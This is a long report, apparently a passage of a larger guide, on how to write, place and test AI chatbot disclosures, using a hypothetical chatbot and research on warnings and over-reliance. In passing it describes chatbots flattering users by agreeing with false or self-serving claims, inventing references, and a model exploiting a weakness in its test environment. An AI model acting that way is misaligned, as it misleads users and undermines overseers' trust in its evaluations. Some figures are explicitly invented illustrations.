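Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% a few hours later and kept changing it after that. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the same model. A customer who saw both companies' figures might think somebody was lying. It is best to use the term only in the full report, with a definition, and to describe the outcome in ordinary words on the summary page.

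### Testing whether people understand

Readers can misunderstand even a carefully worded sentence in ways its writer didn't foresee. Asking them whether a page is clear won't reveal this, because people who have misunderstood it don't know that they have. When Fischer and colleagues showed people labels for AI models, one interviewee said that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". But several interviewees misread its terms, and deciding quickly doesn't help someone who has misread the label.

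A comprehension test asks people to do two kinds of task with the page in front of them. Find-it questions check whether they can locate a fact, and apply-it questions check whether they can use it in a realistic situation. For Osprey's summary page, the questions could include:

- Find it: "Out of 100 references that Osprey gives with web search off, how many lead to nothing real?"
- Apply it: "You are writing a law essay and Osprey suggests five articles. What would you do before citing them?"
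- Find it: "Where does the page explain how to stop the company training on your chats?"
- Apply it: "You tell Osprey that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, and it agrees. What does that tell you?"

People should answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options give hints. The provider has to write down what counts as a correct answer before the test starts, and ideally two people mark the answers separately. The provider should also put the apply-it questions to a few people who haven't seen the page. If nearly all of them say they would look up the articles, a high score among readers of the page doesn't prove that it taught them anything.

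The provider can borrow a pass mark from medicine. EU law requires drug companies to consult patients about the leaflets in medicine packets, and the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes how to test them. At least 90% of literate adults should be able to find each piece of information, and 90% of those should be able to show that they understand it, so at least 81% overall should be able to do both. The mark applies to every question separately, which matters because a good average could hide a dangerous misunderstanding of a single warning.

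The usual test of a leaflet has two rounds of ten people. With 20 people, at least 17 have to answer each question correctly, since 16 would be only 80%. Suppose that for Osprey's question about the medicine, 19 people find the right paragraph but only 13 of them explain it correctly. (These results are invented.) The page fails on that question even though almost everyone found the answer. If the interviewers ask what people thought the paragraph meant, they might learn that some had added the rates of 12 and 32 in 100 together, or wondered which of the three rates applied to them. The provider could then cut the overall rate of 22, which depends on how the testers mixed the conversations anyway, and write:

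> If you say something wrong once, Osprey goes along with it about 12 times in 100. If you insist, it goes along with it about 32 times in 100.

Then it tests the page again with new people. Those who saw the first version would have had practice.

Passing the test shows that people understand the warning, though they may still ignore it.

### How many people to test

Rounds of ten readers are good for finding mistakes, because a misunderstanding that affects a third of readers will almost certainly turn up at least once. But they are too small to measure accurately how many readers understand the text. Even with 20 readers, if 17 answer correctly, the true share among all readers could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. If only 75% of readers understand a paragraph, at least 17 of 20 will still answer correctly in nearly a quarter of such tests.

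Comparing two versions takes far more people. Suppose 60% of readers understand the old paragraph and the provider hopes that 70% will understand the new one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those two shares, the number of people needed for each version is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.84 reflects the conventional choices of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Here the calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, which comes to 353. The provider therefore needs about 350 people per version, or 700 in all, and each person should see only one version.

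The size of the expected improvement matters most, because the formula squares it. Detecting an increase from 60% to 80% would take about 80 people per version, while detecting one from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500. A test with 50 people per version would usually miss an improvement of ten points, and the provider might wrongly conclude that rewriting had not helped.

A 700-person test makes more sense for choosing between two finished versions than for checking every edit. Writers can fix the obvious problems in small rounds of testing first. A company with millions of users can easily afford the large test.

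### Readers an ordinary test misses

The medicine standard refers to literate adults, and online panels mostly recruit people who are comfortable reading on a screen. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 26% of adults on average were at or below the lowest of five main literacy levels. People at that level can read short texts but struggle with dense ones. Many of these adults use chatbots, partly because a chatbot can explain a difficult letter.

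For these readers, it helps to put the action ("Look up every book Osprey gives you") before the reason, keep each sentence to one idea, and include a button that reads the page aloud. The provider should recruit some of them in person, for example through adult education classes, and ask the test questions aloud so that the questions don't also test reading. It should also report their results separately. If 20 of 100 participants read poorly and only half of those understand a warning, the overall result is still 90% if everyone else understands it.

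Translation can undo careful wording. "Osprey makes up books" is simple English, but "make up" also means to put together or to become friends again, and a translator could choose the wrong sense. "Osprey names books that do not exist" is safer. Readability scores don't carry over to other languages either, because Kincaid's team fitted the formula to English. The word "safeguards" has two syllables, but its ordinary German equivalent, "Schutzmaßnahmen", has four. ISO intends its standard for most written languages but gives examples only in English.

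A Welsh speaker has to check the Welsh version of the page against the English meaning, and the provider then has to repeat at least the small rounds of testing in Welsh. Having Osprey translate the page would be cheapest, but Osprey makes twice as many errors in Welsh as in English (an invented figure), so its translation of the warning about Welsh could contain an error.

People who are blind or have poor sight often use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud. It can't read a notice that exists only as a picture, and it may skip one that appears after the page has loaded unless the developers mark it to be announced. It may read "6/100" as "six slash one hundred", so "6 in 100" is better. Tables need marked headings, or the listener hears a string of numbers without knowing which model they belong to.

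Colour doesn't help these listeners, and it can confuse other people. In the research that Bogucka and colleagues review, red made risks seem greater, but people had trouble telling whether orange or yellow meant the higher risk. Labelling each colour with its risk level in words solves both problems.

Many people who use screen readers move through a page by listening to a list of its links. The link "How often does this happen?" in Osprey's sample notice makes no sense on that list, because the sentence before it is missing. "How often Osprey agrees when you are wrong" makes sense both in the notice and on the list. Automatic accessibility checks can find missing labels but are unlikely to catch a vague link like this one. Someone who uses a screen reader every day would probably notice it quickly.

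## Getting users to notice and read it

People in a comprehension test read Osprey's summary page because the provider asks them to, but ordinary users have come to get something done. If they treat the page like privacy policies and software licences, very few will open it. Whether they see a given fact therefore depends largely on where and when it appears.

### How much people read

The most trustworthy studies record what people do instead of asking them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74% chose a "quick join" option that accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Nobody could skip the terms of service page, but students spent an average of only 51 seconds on it. As a result,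 98% missed clauses about sharing their data with the US National Security Agency and employers, and about handing over a first-born child as payment.

The 73-second figure overstates how long a typical student spent on the policy. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) gives a median of 14 seconds for the same students, so half of those who opened the policy left almost at once. The paper also repeats the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, 77.6% of whom skipped the policy. In a 2019 Pew report, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies. Pew surveyed different people, and participants in the experiment thought they were reviewing a website before its launch, which may have made them careless. Still, the gap is large enough to treat what people say about their own reading as an upper limit on how much they read.

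Real shoppers read even less. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. The 2009 draft covers fewer companies but gives more detail. Shoppers opened a licence on 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers and stayed on it for a median of 29 seconds, though a typical licence takes eight to ten minutes to read. The draft left out companies that made customers agree to the licence at the checkout, so these were documents that people could open but didn't have to, like a chatbot's summary page.

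The evidence on chatbots is weaker, because most of it is self-reported and all of it concerns privacy terms. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 US users on whether they review a chatbot's privacy policy or terms. The average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This figure may not hold for users in general, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, about 61% of the sample was under 35, and most had a degree. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) asked 211 UK users what they had actually done, and 23.7% said they had read their chatbot's policy or terms. Going by the NameDrop results, the true share is probably lower.

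Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language but Omitted?*, had 27 people on a campus in China read a chatbot's user agreement and privacy policy, first as they normally would and then word by word. After the careful reading, they could say about twice as much about the contents, and they rated their understanding of the privacy policy at 4.81 out of 7, up from 3.48. Some of that gain may come from seeing the text twice, since everyone did the careful reading second. Even after reading carefully, few mentioned how the company trains its models on user data, and 10 of 15 interviewees still had worries about privacy.

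There seem to be no published figures on how many ordinary users open a system card, a behaviour specification or a provider's safety page. Hugging Face has asked people which sections of a model card they would read first, but that doesn't show how many open one. Providers could easily count visits to their own pages. Publishing the counts would at least show whether these documents have hundreds of readers or millions, though some visitors would be journalists and automated programs.

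The nearest measurement from a chatbot is of advertising disclosures. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots that inserted advertisements into their answers, and some participants saw a link disclosing this. Of those 60 people, 4 clicked on the link, 27 noticed the disclosure without clicking, and 29 did neither. If a safety notice did equally well, about half of users would notice it and one in 15 would follow the link to the summary page. That may be optimistic, because an advertisement in the middle of a cover letter is much stranger than a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

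### Why people skip it

Users are often right to skip a disclosure page. As an invented example, suppose that Osprey's summary page takes three minutes to read and that one reader in 50 thereby avoids a mistake costing an hour. The average reader then spends 180 seconds to save 72. Among law students, who often need references, one in five might avoid such a mistake, for an average saving of 12 minutes each. Urging everyone to read the page would waste most people's time, but law students have good reason to read it and can't know that until they have. A link that mentions made-up references would give them more reason to click than one labelled "Learn more".

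The 2009 draft by Bakos and colleagues suggests that people weigh the effort of reading against its benefits in roughly this way. Shoppers opened licences more often when the company was small or the software was free and looked a little suspicious. They may have relied on the bigger companies' reputations instead. If chatbot users do the same, they will read the disclosures of the best-known chatbots least.

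Some designs make skipping even more attractive. NameDrop's quick-join button let people bypass the policy in one click, while opening it only added work. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 people ticked an "I agree" box without opening the link beside it. Steinfeld showed another group the 451-word statement itself, and they looked at it for close to a minute. That is about half the time needed to read it at a normal speed, but far longer than most people spend on a statement they have to open through a link. A chatbot should therefore show the text instead of linking to it, and keep it short enough to be useful to people who read only part of it.

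Users also stop noticing a message after seeing it many times, which is called habituation. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* explains that habituation is a form of learning, distinct from tired eyes or muscles. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in brain scans, where the response to an image weakens as the image is repeated.

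Part of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs 15 seconds to read a sentence they already know. The drop does harm when people have stopped looking by the time the message matters. If one in 20 of a student's questions to Osprey produces references (an invented figure), a warning about references under every answer will appear, on average, under 19 answers without references before the first answer that has them.

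### Choosing the place and the moment

A notice at sign-up reaches every account holder once, and the provider can require users to make a decision before they continue. But new users are in a hurry and have no particular question yet, and the information may not matter to them for months. In 2015, Rebecca Balebako and colleagues had people play a quiz app and varied when its privacy notice appeared. People remembered the notice better when they saw it during the game than in the app store.

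Sign-up is still the right place for choices that take effect immediately. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people, of whom only 15 had opted out of letting the company train on their chats and fewer than a third knew they could. Osprey's provider could put that switch on the sign-up screen, with neither option preselected.

An always-visible notice, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box, is easy to add and to find. It can work well over a single session. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment that showed users a card before the chat and then banners above and below the messages throughout. Nearly everyone remembered the AI label, and 79.1% remembered a longer notice that the chatbot had instructions to change the user's opinion. Recall overstates how many people noticed a label, though, since 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they remembered one.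 More importantly, one conversation is too short for users to become habituated to a notice, and a real user may have the same line on the screen for a year.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared disclaimer positions directly. Fifty-two people read short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top, then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5, with no significant difference between positions. But participants reported moderate influence even when there was no disclaimer (the 3.12 average), so their ratings are weak evidence about where to put one.

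Users would take longer to start ignoring warnings if providers used them sparingly. In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose a standard warning box for contracts. Sellers could use it only for terms that are worse than customers expect, with the most important first. A chatbot provider could adopt the same rule for its permanent line. It could then write "Osprey sometimes makes up books and articles", but not "Osprey can make mistakes", because most people know that already.

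Notices shown at the moment of risk reach users while they can still act, and appear rarely enough that users keep noticing them. The best evidence comes from web browsers. In 2008 Serge Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which lure readers to fake websites. Of those whose browser blocked the page with a warning, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that didn't block the page.

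Osprey usually can't detect which of its answers are wrong, whereas a browser can check an address against a list of known fakes. Osprey can only warn users in situations where errors are common, such as when it gives a reference, and most of those warnings will be unnecessary. It will also miss some errors, and people may assume that an answer without a warning is safe. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones. People also forget which items had a warning. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants said they had seen warning labels on headlines, but soon afterwards they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had them.

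Even a warning that people can't avoid may not change what they do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing an AI-written version of their opinion, and again before choosing between that version and their own. About 23% of writers without a warning edited the AI's text, and none of the warnings reliably changed that rate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, suggests that features that make an answer easier to check, such as links to sources, are more promising than general warnings. These features are associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

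Providers appear to be moving away from warning users at the moment of risk. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study of how AI models from OpenAI, Google and about a dozen others answered 500 health questions. Fewer answers now include a disclaimer that the chatbot can't replace professional medical advice. Repeating that disclaimer under every health answer would have led users to stop noticing it, but nothing suggests that the companies replaced it with better-targeted warnings.

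Reminders on a fixed schedule, such as the companion laws' notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, carry their own risks. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, two researchers argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Although this is an argument rather than a test result, it is a good reason to test reminders with lonely users before requiring them for everyone.

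Information provided only on request interrupts nobody and can be as long as it needs to be, but few people ask for it, and those who do may not find it. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of five chatbot providers in November 2025 for *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. They found Anthropic's easily, but Google's were scattered, and they found only a general generative AI policy where they expected one specific to Gemini. A worried parent who had this much trouble finding a document would probably give up.

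People may prefer asking the chatbot to clicking a disclosure link. In the advertising experiment, only 4 participants clicked the link, but roughly 18 typed a question or complaint about the advertisements into the chat. Osprey's provider should expect questions like "Can I trust your references?" and have Osprey answer them from the summary page, with a link to it, because an answer generated without that page might itself be made up.

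Putting this together, the provider could place its six facts as follows:

| Fact about Osprey | Where it appears | When |
|---|---|---|
| It makes up books and articles | Directly above the references | Whenever an answer includes references |
| It may agree with you when you are wrong | Beside the answer | When a user repeats a claim that Osprey has disputed |
| It makes more errors in Welsh | At the top of the chat | At the first message in Welsh |
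| The company trains on chats unless you switch this off | Sign-up screen, next to the switch | Before the first chat |
| It is good at summarising text you paste in | Summary page | On request |
| The company rates the risk of catastrophic misuse as low | Summary page | On request |

The trigger for agreement is the least reliable. It works for people who insist on a false statement, the group with whom Osprey failed more often in its invented tests, but misses anyone whose false statement Osprey accepts the first time. The provider would therefore also need to keep the fact that Osprey may agree with false statements in the permanent line.

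### Leaving the reading to others

Some people think low readership hardly matters, because journalists, researchers and consumer groups read disclosures on everyone's behalf. In economists' version of this argument, called the informed minority, a seller who can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer everyone good terms to keep the careful ones.

Whether this works depends on how many buyers read the terms and how much good terms cost the seller. Suppose 100 people would each pay $100 for a program that costs almost nothing to copy, and better terms would cost the seller $20 per customer. With the better terms, the seller earns $8,000. With the worse terms, it earns $10,000 less $100 for each reader who walks away, so it has no reason to offer the better terms unless at least 20 of the 100 people read them. Bakos and colleagues reach the same 20% threshold in their draft,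 using the price of a year's software support as a rough guide to the cost of good terms. They found that only about one person in 1,000 read the terms, which is 1/200 of that threshold.

Cheap improvements take less pressure. Adding a sentence to a summary page costs a provider almost nothing, so the prospect of losing a few customers, or of one bad headline, may be enough. Probably only a handful of people had found the relevant page about the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days of release because some of them had an audience. Bakos and colleagues accept that reputation may restrain sellers where the informed minority can't. Retraining a model to flatter people less is expensive, however, and would take much more pressure.

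People who read disclosures on users' behalf must also care about the same things as those users. A technology reporter will probably write about a model that exploits a weakness in its test environment and ignore one that makes twice as many errors in Welsh. These readers also need detailed information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers often mentioned safety evaluations and limitations but rarely described them in depth. Researchers can run their own tests, but that takes time and money, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time they publish.

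What the readers learn then has to reach other users. In the same draft, Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular websites that might discuss software licences, including Consumer Reports and Wired News. Across 148,552 visits to software companies, only three shoppers had looked at information about licences on any of those sites. The UK chatbot survey is more encouraging. In it, 26.1% of people said they had learned about chatbot privacy from blogs or forums. Half of those had not read the policy, so about 13% of respondents relied on other people's reading instead of their own. Even so, an article someone read months earlier won't be on the screen when Osprey invents a reference.

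Software could do some of this reading. Volunteers at the project Terms of Service; Didn't Read already assess companies' terms, and Zhang and colleagues describe research that uses language models to classify the contents of privacy policies. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want system cards in a standard, machine-readable form, which would help programs compare products. A user could also give a chatbot a 212-page system card, ask what matters to someone who takes several medicines, and get an answer more tailored to them than a journalist's article could be.

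But few users think to ask, and the chatbot may have the same faults that the card describes. If Osprey summarises its own full report, it could leave out the line about Welsh or make up a failure rate. A user who asks "You're safe to use for this, aren't you?" also invites it to agree. A model from another company would be better, provided it cites a page for each claim and the user checks the important ones against the report.

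## What disclosure does to trust and reliance

Experiments on AI warnings suggest that users commonly read and understand a warning like Osprey's, then carry on as before. They often think slightly less of the system but use its answers in much the same way. With a few designs, people made better decisions although their opinion of the system hardly changed.

### Why lower trust is not the goal

The aim of a warning is appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept a chatbot's right answers and reject its wrong ones. A drop in trust doesn't show that a provider's warning has achieved this, because someone who distrusts everything the chatbot writes will reject its right answers too.

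Suppose a student asks Osprey 100 questions and it gets 80 right. The student can't tell the good answers from the bad ones and follows 90% of each. Then a general warning makes the student more suspicious, and they follow only 70% of each. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Student follows the answer | Student doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey is right | 72 before the warning, 56 after | 8 before, 24 after (under-reliance) |
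| Osprey is wrong | 18 before, 14 after (over-reliance) | 2 before, 6 after |

The student made 74 good decisions before the warning (72 + 2) and 62 after it (56 + 6). The warning led them to reject four more wrong answers, but also 16 more right ones. This count is harsh, because a student who rejects a right answer may still find it elsewhere, though that takes time.

Blanket suspicion does more harm when the system is more accurate. If Osprey were right half the time, the student would make 50 good decisions in 100 no matter what share of its answers they followed. Several of the experiments below used AI advice that was wrong half the time, so their results understate the harm suspicion would do with a good chatbot.

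Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use a ratio that distinguishes general suspicion from the ability to judge which advice is wrong. They divide the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice they follow, counting only cases where the person had first given a different answer. By a simple version of this measure, the student scores 1 both before the warning (90 ÷ 90) and after it (70 ÷ 70), so they have become warier without learning which answers to doubt. With a better warning, they might follow 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which would raise the ratio to 1.7 and result in 78 good decisions.

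Under-reliance also happens outside invented examples. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses conversations students had with ChatGPT while working on quiz problems. In 14.6% of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, compared with about 4% in which they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. Part of the gap may reflect how often ChatGPT was right, since more correct suggestions give students more chances to ignore one.

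Telling people to be sceptical of AI advice can make them perform worse. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from the German research centre TRR 318, describes image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice was deliberately made worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to reduce it.

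### A warning about flattery

In an experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues directly tested the kind of notice Osprey's provider wants to use. They recruited people online who had been in a personal dispute, for example after excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 participants in the final sample discussed their own dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o from before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

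One group saw no banner, a second saw the identity label and a third saw the warning about flattery, both quoted earlier. The fourth group saw that warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed above the chat throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

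The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A *d* of −0.18 means the average rating was 18% of a standard deviation lower with the banner than without it. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the banner would give the lower rating about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect.

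| Measure | "AI, not human" | May agree when you are wrong | The same, plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust (does it seem sincere and ethical?) | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust (does it seem capable and reliable?) | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05, not significant | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
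| Willingness to make amends | +0.03, not significant | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

The last two rows measure the chatbot's influence on people's judgement, and none of the banners reliably changed either of them.

However, the results don't prove that the warnings had no influence on judgement. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. The 95% confidence intervals for feeling in the right run from −0.19 to +0.03 for the shorter warning and from −0.20 to +0.02 for the longer one. Both results are inconclusive by that standard, because a reduction of up to 0.2 is still plausible. The evidence on amends is firmer, because the interval for the longer warning rules out a worthwhile benefit. An effect of −0.08 is not very different from one of −0.11, so the contrast between changed opinions and unchanged judgement is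 less sharp than the paper's title suggests. But even on the most favourable reading, the effect is far too small to count as protection.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The data fit this best, since neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. Another is that a general warning doesn't feel personal, because people readily accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. The last is that a warning gives people a false sense that they understand the system, which makes them less careful. The experiment tested none of these directly.

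The design has other limits. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment did not measure how much influence the flattery had to begin with. For that, the researchers rely on *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which compared flattering chatbots with less flattering ones and whose method they reused. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them becoming less sure of it would be no improvement. The researchers also measured intentions after one short chat, so it is not known who actually apologised.

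Unlike Osprey's notice, the banners also did not suggest a remedy. Asking users whether they trust Osprey less would be the wrong way for the provider to test whether the notice works.

### Warnings to people who write with AI

Writers can fix problems with the AI's text themselves, by editing it or using their own. But in the study of 669 writers described earlier, even pop-ups they had to acknowledge did not reliably change how often they edited.

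*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found that warning writers about AI's effects on their text did not significantly change how often they chose the AI's version over their own. Writers who saw no warning chose the AI's version 57.8% of the time. Some warnings said that AI tends to make writers' political opinions seem more extreme, an effect that a different group of writers had earlier rated at only 35 out of 100 for acceptability. Other warnings mentioned effects that writers like, such as clearer text, or a mixture of both.

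Ignorance therefore doesn't seem to explain why people accept AI text that misrepresents them. They may have reasonably decided that the gain in clarity was worth it, in which case the warning didn't fail. Or they may have believed that AI distorts opinions in general but not noticed it in the text they were reading. The warning described only a tendency, so writers had to work out for themselves whether it applied. These two explanations call for different remedies, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

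The researchers then tried to stop the AI from distorting writers' positions. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. Generating several versions and choosing the least distorting one helped, but writers liked the results less.

Telling writers that an AI might have values of its own may have more effect. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI's text after learning this. A writer who thinks the AI has opinions has a reason to look for them in the text. But lower reliance is an improvement only if the writers rejected the passages that misrepresented them and kept the rest.

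### Teaching people how the system works

Explanations longer than a sentence or two may also fail to reduce over-reliance. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their final year of school a text of about one page. It explained how ChatGPT produces text, what its limits and risks are, and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. A control group read only a short general introduction. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

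| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected ChatGPT's right answers | 37% | 19% |

Only the difference in rejecting right answers was statistically significant. By the ratio used above, students who read the full text followed right answers about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones, compared with about 1.4 times in the control group. If anything, they became warier without getting better at spotting mistakes. They also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits.

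The study had only 36 students, so finding no reduction in over-reliance proves little. Based on the published figures, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 27-percentage-point fall in accepting wrong answers to a 13-point rise. The design may also exaggerate under-reliance, because students who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list that no longer contained it. If ChatGPT was right, students who wanted to solve the puzzle themselves could not give the correct answer. Puppart and Aru cite earlier studies by other researchers in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

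In this experiment, the students who read the full text accepted ChatGPT's answers less often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment to support their idea that a false sense of understanding makes people rely on AI more, but the results don't support that idea.

Two hours of teaching worked better than four minutes of reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. Some attended a workshop where they predicted whether a chatbot would answer a question well, tried it, judged the answer and revised the question. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question, which was sometimes too vague to get a useful answer.

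Pupils from the workshop used the vague questions less often than the other pupils (52% of the time, compared with 67%). When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. The two groups behaved much the same on well-written questions, so the workshop pupils had become more selective, as appropriate reliance requires.

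The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. A chatbot provider can't make its users attend a workshop, but it could borrow the method. For example, Osprey could invite new users to find the fake book in a list of five before their first research question.

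### Telling people how often the system is right

A number can help people decide how far to rely on a system, as long as it describes the task they are doing. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. They earned a bonus if a randomly chosen final guess was right.

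Each participant had one of three AI advisers, which were right in one, two and three of five cases respectively. Half the participants learned how many cases their adviser got right. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so people should have ignored the worst adviser, which was right 20% of the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched to its guess: not told, told | Change in people's accuracy: not told, told |
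|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22%, 14% | −5 points, about 0 |
| 40% | 24%, 17% | −2, +2 |
| 60% | 25%, 23% | About +10, about +10 |

Without the accuracy figure, people relied on all three AI advisers about equally. On average they expected the AI to be right in three cases out of five, which was true only of the best adviser. Knowing the real accuracy made people rely less on the two weak advisers but didn't change how much they relied on the best one. So a disclosure like this matters most when the system is worse than people expect. That supports asking whether users already believe a fact before including it in a disclosure.

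The benefit to accuracy is less certain than the change in reliance. With the worst adviser, both groups finished at almost the same level, 26% and 25%, but the uninformed group had started higher, at about 31%, so its accuracy had further to fall. The middle adviser provides better evidence of a benefit. People who knew its accuracy finished at 44% and those who didn't at 38%, a significant difference.

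Osprey's provider couldn't easily copy this. The participants saw a figure for the five transcripts in front of them, whereas someone asking Osprey about a rash would get an average from a test of other questions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, would mean to an everyday user, and suggests simpler summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. Osprey could come closest by showing an error rate for a narrow task, such as 6 fake references in 100, when it produces references. Even then, people might not act on the number consistently. Participants who knew their adviser was right only one time in five still switched to its guess in 14% of cases.

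### Marking the answers to doubt

The most encouraging results come from putting the warning inside the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. They could follow the links in the answers or search the web themselves.

In one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". People in this group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. They also agreed with the AI less often. With impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", accuracy was 67.9%, which was not significantly higher than when the AI never expressed doubt.

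Kim and colleagues placed the doubtful phrases at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The phrases seem to have helped by prompting people to check. Participants reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure", compared with 23% of the other answers. Expressing doubt mainly when the AI is wrong should help more. If the AI expressed doubt in every answer, people would probably start to ignore it.

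This result is almost the reverse of the one in the flattery experiment. People's beliefs about how trustworthy the AI was did not change significantly, but their decisions improved. Even with the phrase, they did slightly worse than people with no AI, who got 74.2% right. It is hard to benefit from an AI that is wrong half the time, even if it expresses uncertainty.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 120 people use an AI search tool to choose between cars by comparing cargo space with length. On the last and hardest comparison, the tool was likely to give a wrong measurement at first. Some people saw plain text, while others saw numbers coloured red if the model had assigned them a low probability.

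On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose the right car when the answer was in plain text. That rose to 53% when the doubtful figures were marked in red, and to 58% when the ones more likely to be right were also marked in green. The colours did not significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was, but more people asked it again.

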